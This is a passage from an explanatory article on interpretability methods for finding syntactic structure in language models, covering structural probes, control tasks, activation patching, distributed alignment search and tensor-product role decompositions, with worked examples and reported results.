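Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree, and *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> are the model's vectors for the two words. The vectors also hold much that is unrelated to syntax, so *B* keeps only the directions in which distance resembles tree distance. Training adjusts *B* on sentences with known trees and leaves the language model unchanged.

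As an invented example, suppose *B* maps "was" to (0, 0), "chef" to (1, 0) and "store" to (1, 1.73). After rounding, the squared distances are 1 between "chef" and "was", 3 between "store" and "chef", and 4 between "store" and "was", which match the numbers of links between the words. To recover a tree for the whole sentence, researchers join all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. A second matrix transforms the word vectors so that the squared length of each one approximates the word's depth in the tree, and these depths give each link a direction.

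Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included word vectors that carry no information about the surrounding sentence. According to the website Oliver's Notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links in the Penn Treebank's test sentences from BERT and 82.5% from a larger version. This measure, the undirected attachment score, ignores the direction of the links. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, gives examples in which several plural nouns stand between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject close to its verb, but it also made mistakes that a parser would not, such as linking "the" to a verb.

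None of this shows that BERT uses the trees. The probe learned *B* from correct trees, and BERT has no access to *B* or to the distances it produces. Hewitt makes the same distinction in the introduction. A probe can establish that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract, but whether the model has learned it is a different question. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which structural probe accuracy did not predict the models' performance on minimal pairs.

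### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe trains on correct answers, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. For example, a part-of-speech probe could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing the real task with a control task that only the probe could have learned.

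*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one. The researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the text so that each word has its random label wherever it appears. No language model can have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

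selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If one probe scored 97% on real labels and 94% on random ones, and another scored 95% and 70% (invented figures), the second would be far better evidence about the language model despite its lower accuracy on real labels. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech labels, meaning that they had a larger gap between the two scores, at similar accuracy on real labels. The neural probes were more accurate at predicting links between words. Restraining the neural probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual method, often failed to do so.

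*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a linguistic task. The paper proposes weakening the model's vectors instead of randomising the labels. The choice may matter little in practice, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) applied both criteria to part-of-speech probes in English, French and Spanish and found that they largely agreed.

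*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's vectors encode the property being probed. That is reasonable as a defence against memorisation, but a selective probe for trees could still be relying on word meaning, which the vectors also encode, rather than grammar.

### Grammar or word meaning

In "the chef chopped the onions", a probe could guess most of the links from knowing that chefs chop and onions get chopped. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this kind of cue by testing probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences, which they call Jabberwocky sentences. In an invented example, "the blicket dorped the wugs", a reader can still tell which word is the subject because "the" and the word endings remain.

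"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" trained two kinds of probe on vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal sentences, then tested them on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. Both probes did worse with every model. For one probe, the attachment score fell by 15.4 points on average, and BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%. The original scores therefore depended a good deal on word meaning.

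It is harder to say how much the probe relied on meaning. The nonsense words are unfamiliar to the language model as well as to the probe, so some of the drop may come from worse vectors. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude, more modestly, that nobody has said what score would count as knowing syntax.

### Swapping states between sentences

Intervening on a model's internal states is a better test of whether it uses the structure. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two nearly identical sentences, copy one internal state from the second run into the first, and measure how the prediction changes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* applied this method to sentences in which a word such as "who" fills a later gap. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there because "who" is the object of "liked", whereas "The man knows that the teacher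 liked" still needs an object such as "her".

The effect of a patch is

log [ *p*(full stop) / *p*("her") before the patch × *p*("her") / *p*(full stop) after it ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full stop is nine times as likely as "her" after the "who" sentence, and that replacing a state with one from the "that" sentence makes "her" three times as likely as the full stop. The score is log(9 × 3) = log 27, or about 3.3. A patch with no effect scores 0.

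The study patched individual attention heads and other components in five models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. It compared seven constructions with such gaps, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same three attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect in all seven. These heads also mattered in 20 natural sentences from a treebank. A control task of similar length, which required recalling the country a capital city belongs to, showed a different pattern.

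The researchers also looked at versions of the model saved during training. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in English text as pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is you"). The patching scores for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level after 4,000 training steps, while the scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. The model nevertheless ended up using the same heads for both constructions, which is good evidence that it had found something they have in common.

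The result did not extend to words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. For example, "No student has liked any" can begin a sentence, but "The student has liked any" cannot. The study examined eight such contexts and found that different components mattered in different contexts, with no shared mechanism.

To test whether the three heads affected more than the predictions used to find them, the researchers multiplied the heads' output by factors between 0.8 and 1.5. As the factor rose, accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs with gaps rose or stayed level in nearly every category. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also improved, but only where another noun stood between the subject and the verb. The researchers suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies in general. But accuracy on centre-embedded clauses did not noticeably improve,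 and a head that only fetches information from a distant earlier word could help with both gaps and agreement.

The same manipulation also changed Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on HANS, which was 52.3% without intervention. When the researchers scaled the heads involved in processing gaps by 0.8, accuracy fell to 51.6%, and when they scaled them by 1.5, it rose to 54.9%. They changed nothing else, so the 2.6-point gain is better evidence about mechanism than an equal gain between two separately trained models. The gain is small, though, and amplifying an equal number of other heads would show whether the choice of heads mattered.

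### The same direction in different languages

An abstract mechanism might work across languages as well as across constructions. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The three constructions they used were subject–verb agreement in number, the gender of a pronoun that refers back to a name, and questions with a gap. Not every language has all three. Chinese verbs, for example, do not mark number.

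Instead of copying a whole state, they learned a single direction within it and swapped only the part of the state that lies along that direction. The method is called distributed alignment search. If *b* is the state for one sentence, *s* the state for its counterpart and *a* a learned vector of length 1, the new state is

*b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*

Training chooses *a* so that swapping this one component changes the prediction, for instance from "is" to "are" after "The man near the cabinet". The researchers learned *a* in one language and made the same swap in another.

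In all four models and all three constructions, the swaps had a significantly larger effect in other languages than two controls did. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, at all nine sentence positions tested. Transfer between languages written in different scripts also exceeded the controls, so it does not depend entirely on shared spellings.

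Learned directions may not generalise beyond the examples used to find them. *Fine-Grained Analysis* found that directions learned from 200 examples did not generalise to sentences with new words and a new template, whereas the results of plain patching hardly changed. Boguraev and colleagues addressed this concern by testing number agreement and gaps with new output words, and transfer was still mostly above the controls.

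A shared number feature also does not imply a shared tree. In "The man near the cabinet is", the subject is the first noun, so a model that marked the first noun as singular or plural, without grouping any words, would respond to the swap in the same way. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows that such features affect the prediction but does not reveal the complete mechanism. For example, a direction learned from English might transfer poorly to Arabic because Arabic has a dual form as well as a singular and a plural, but the method could not identify the dual as the cause.

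### Distances that the probe never learned

A probe trained on one style of tree can find only what that style records. Chen and Chin looked for structure beyond it by choosing pairs of words whose distance in the training trees never varies. They wrote 1,000 sets of three questions:

| Embedded clause | Example | Links between "him/he" and the second verb | Probe distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
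| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | baseline |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | larger |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | smaller |

The distance was larger in the infinitival question and smaller in the finite one in all 13 models tested, at a majority of layers. The typical shift was 0.1 to 0.3, on distances of about 2 to 3. If the probe recovered only the trees it had learned, the distance would be the same in all three. The models came from four families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

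Word order explains only half of this. "To" separates "him" from "eat" in the infinitival question, which could increase the distance between their vectors, but the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both of the others. Chen and Chin propose an explanation from Minimalist syntax, a theory associated with Chomsky, in which a sentence is built in closed units called phases. In "he ate", the subject and verb are in the same phase. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates them. If words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors, the distances should shift as they did. Phase theory doesn't cover vectors, so this link is an extra assumption.

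To check whether the main verb caused the difference, Chen and Chin used "expect" in both kinds of clause ("What did she expect he ate?"), and the difference remained in all 13 models. But "he ate" and "him eat" also differ in word form, and a model might have learned only that such forms go together. Patching rules this out because the sentence stays the same. In "What did she expect him to eat?", Chen and Chin replaced the state of "expect" with the state of "think" from the matching question. If the models track phases, "what" and "him" should move apart, and "him" and "eat" should move closer together. Putting "expect" into the "think" question should have the opposite effects.

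All four shifts went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. If the directions were random, this would be expected in fewer than one of the 13 models, or in about three if the second swap merely mirrored the first and only two directions were independent. Swapping verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect. Some models did not fit the predictions. In Qwen-3-4B, for instance, "him" and "eat" moved apart when they should have moved closer.

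This is fair evidence that the main verb's state affects how the models represent the words after it, in a way that depends on the type of clause, but it is weaker evidence for phases in particular. Representing "think" as a verb that "he" and a tensed verb will follow helps a model predict the next word, and that expectation could change the later vectors without any closed units. The patch also changed probe distances, which are internal, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' answers depend on them.

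### Moving a word to another part of the sentence

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the answers themselves. They hypothesised that a network's vectors combine each word with its role, such as "subject noun" or "adjective modifying the object". If *f*<sub>i</sub> is a vector for a word and *r*<sub>i</sub> a vector for its role, a state should be close to

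*W*(Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>i</sub>) + *b*

In this formula, ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and *W* and *b* convert the sum to the size and form of the network's states. The researchers choose a list of roles and assign them to the words. Training then finds the vectors, *W* and *b* that best reproduce the network's states.

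The most detailed tests ran GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, logic, computer code, and three that transform English sentences (into the passive, from past to present tense, and into questions). McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's states for the input, at all 25 layers, with the output of the formula. With roles designed for each task, the model did almost as well as before. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic.

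A sum of word–role pairs is easy to edit by subtracting one pair and adding another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the pair "polite, adjective of the object" from the model's states and added "polite, adjective of the subject". The model should then convert the sentence to the present tense as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98.0% of the time, those that moved a relative clause 95.8%, and those that moved a prepositional phrase 89.2%. When a relative clause moved, a verb inside it also had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with 100 trials of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

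These edits might have worked by changing a word's position in the sequence and not its place in the structure. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that are the same in linear terms:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

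Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the first moves it from a phrase inside the subject to the object, and the second from the object to a phrase inside the object. Either edit would work on either sentence if the model's states recorded only position, whereas each would work only on its own sentence if they recorded structure. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with two figures per cell because each pair contains two sentences.

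| Task | Modifier | Adjective moves | Edit matches the structure | Edit matches only the linear move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | later | 100, 94 | 0, 0 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | earlier | 100, 94 | 3, 0 |
| Passive | Relative clause | later | 100, 99 | 0, 3 |
| Passive | Relative clause | earlier | 100, 100 | 53, 7 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | later | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
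| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | earlier | 100, 100 | 3, 7 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | later | 98, 100 | 4, 38 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | earlier | 98, 100 | 39, 61 |

Edits that respected the structure succeeded at least 94% of the time. Edits that respected only linear order averaged 2% with prepositional phrases and 26% with relative clauses. If the representation were purely structural, the linear-order edits would never have succeeded, so the results with relative clauses suggest that the model's states mix structure with something else. Even so, this is the strongest evidence among these studies that a model's answers depend on sentence structure, because the answers contradicted a definite prediction of the linear alternative.

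The structural information was also spread across the states of later words. When the researchers replaced one word with another, editing only that word's state worked nearly as well as editing the later words' states too, but it worked much less well when they changed a word's role.

### An effect that net accuracy hid

Interventions are often scored by how much accuracy falls, and this measure can fail in the same way as an accuracy gain, by reducing many changed answers to one number. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied trees in the prompt instead of trees over the words of a sentence. The model was given a small drawing of a tree with numbered nodes and had to write the shortest path between two or three of them. One probe learned to predict the distance between nodes from the model's states, much as Hewitt and Manning's does for words, and another learned to predict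 each node's depth.

The researchers then removed the six directions that the probes had found, replacing each state *x* with *x* − *Px*, where *P* is the projection onto those directions. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that normally solved 88.5% of the path problems, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which its states varied most while it reasoned. On school mathematics problems that the model had answered correctly, removing the equivalent directions for distance lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for removing the same number of random directions.

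Dawes and colleagues also tested the model on 82 questions from the HiBench benchmark about the common ancestor of nodes in a tree. It got 40.24% right both before and after the removal. Judged by accuracy alone, the probed directions did not matter. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Directions removed | Right before and still right | Wrong before and now right | Total right |
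|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | 0 of 49 | 33 (40.24%) |
| Found by the probes | 17 of 33 | 16 of 49 | 33 (40.24%) |
| Random | 24 of 33 | 11 of 49 | 35 (42.68%) |

Removing the probed directions made 16 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right. Only 51.5% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 72.7% after the random removal. The sample is small, and the difference is seven answers, a little under two standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent. The random removal also changed 20 answers. Dawes and colleagues call their results outside the path problems exploratory. Still, the table shows that identical accuracy before and after an intervention does not prove that the intervention did nothing.

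The probes' accuracy at recovering the trees was also a poor guide to how much the model relied on the information they recovered. Before training the probes, the researchers had reduced each state to the ten directions in which the states varied most. When they kept 50 directions instead, the probes became more accurate, but removing the directions the probes found changed the model's output less.

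### What the analyst supplies

Each of these methods starts from a hypothesis about what to look for, and a good fit can partly reflect that hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles by hand, and they point out that their formula can succeed whenever those roles contain at least as much information as the network's own. For example, roles that count positions from both ends of a list can fit a network that encodes only positions from the left. A close fit therefore does not show that the network encodes every distinction in the chosen roles.

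A scheme with more roles does not always fit better, though. When small networks had to copy or rearrange lists of letters, a scheme with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours fitted worse than one with 21 roles based on position. McCoy and colleagues also tested the formula on sentences containing word–role pairs that they had left out of its training. On all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic, it did much better than it could have if the model stored each pair as a separate item, so the formula is unlikely to have just memorised the states.

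In the same paper, McCoy and colleagues also examined the state at the full stop in seven language models, because information about the whole sentence could collect there. For sentences of varying structure, linear roles, which are based on position, reproduced the sentence much more accurately than syntactic roles, and the researchers concluded that these states mainly record word order. In GPT-OSS, linear roles came close to syntactic ones on the language tasks when the formula replaced all the states, and only the swapped edits clearly separated the two. A researcher who had tried only one kind of role, or looked only at full stops, could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model.

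A shared mechanism also captures less than a whole tree. The three attention heads in Pythia connect a word such as "who" to a later gap, and the directions that Boguraev and colleagues found carry a single feature, such as number. The roles in GPT-OSS come from a fixed list, in which "adjective modifying the object of the prepositional phrase that modifies the subject noun" is one label with no internal parts. Each further level of nesting would need new labels, whereas a grammar builds any depth from the same few rules. The structural probe recovers a tree for the entire sentence, but reading that tree leaves BERT's states, and therefore its answers, unchanged.
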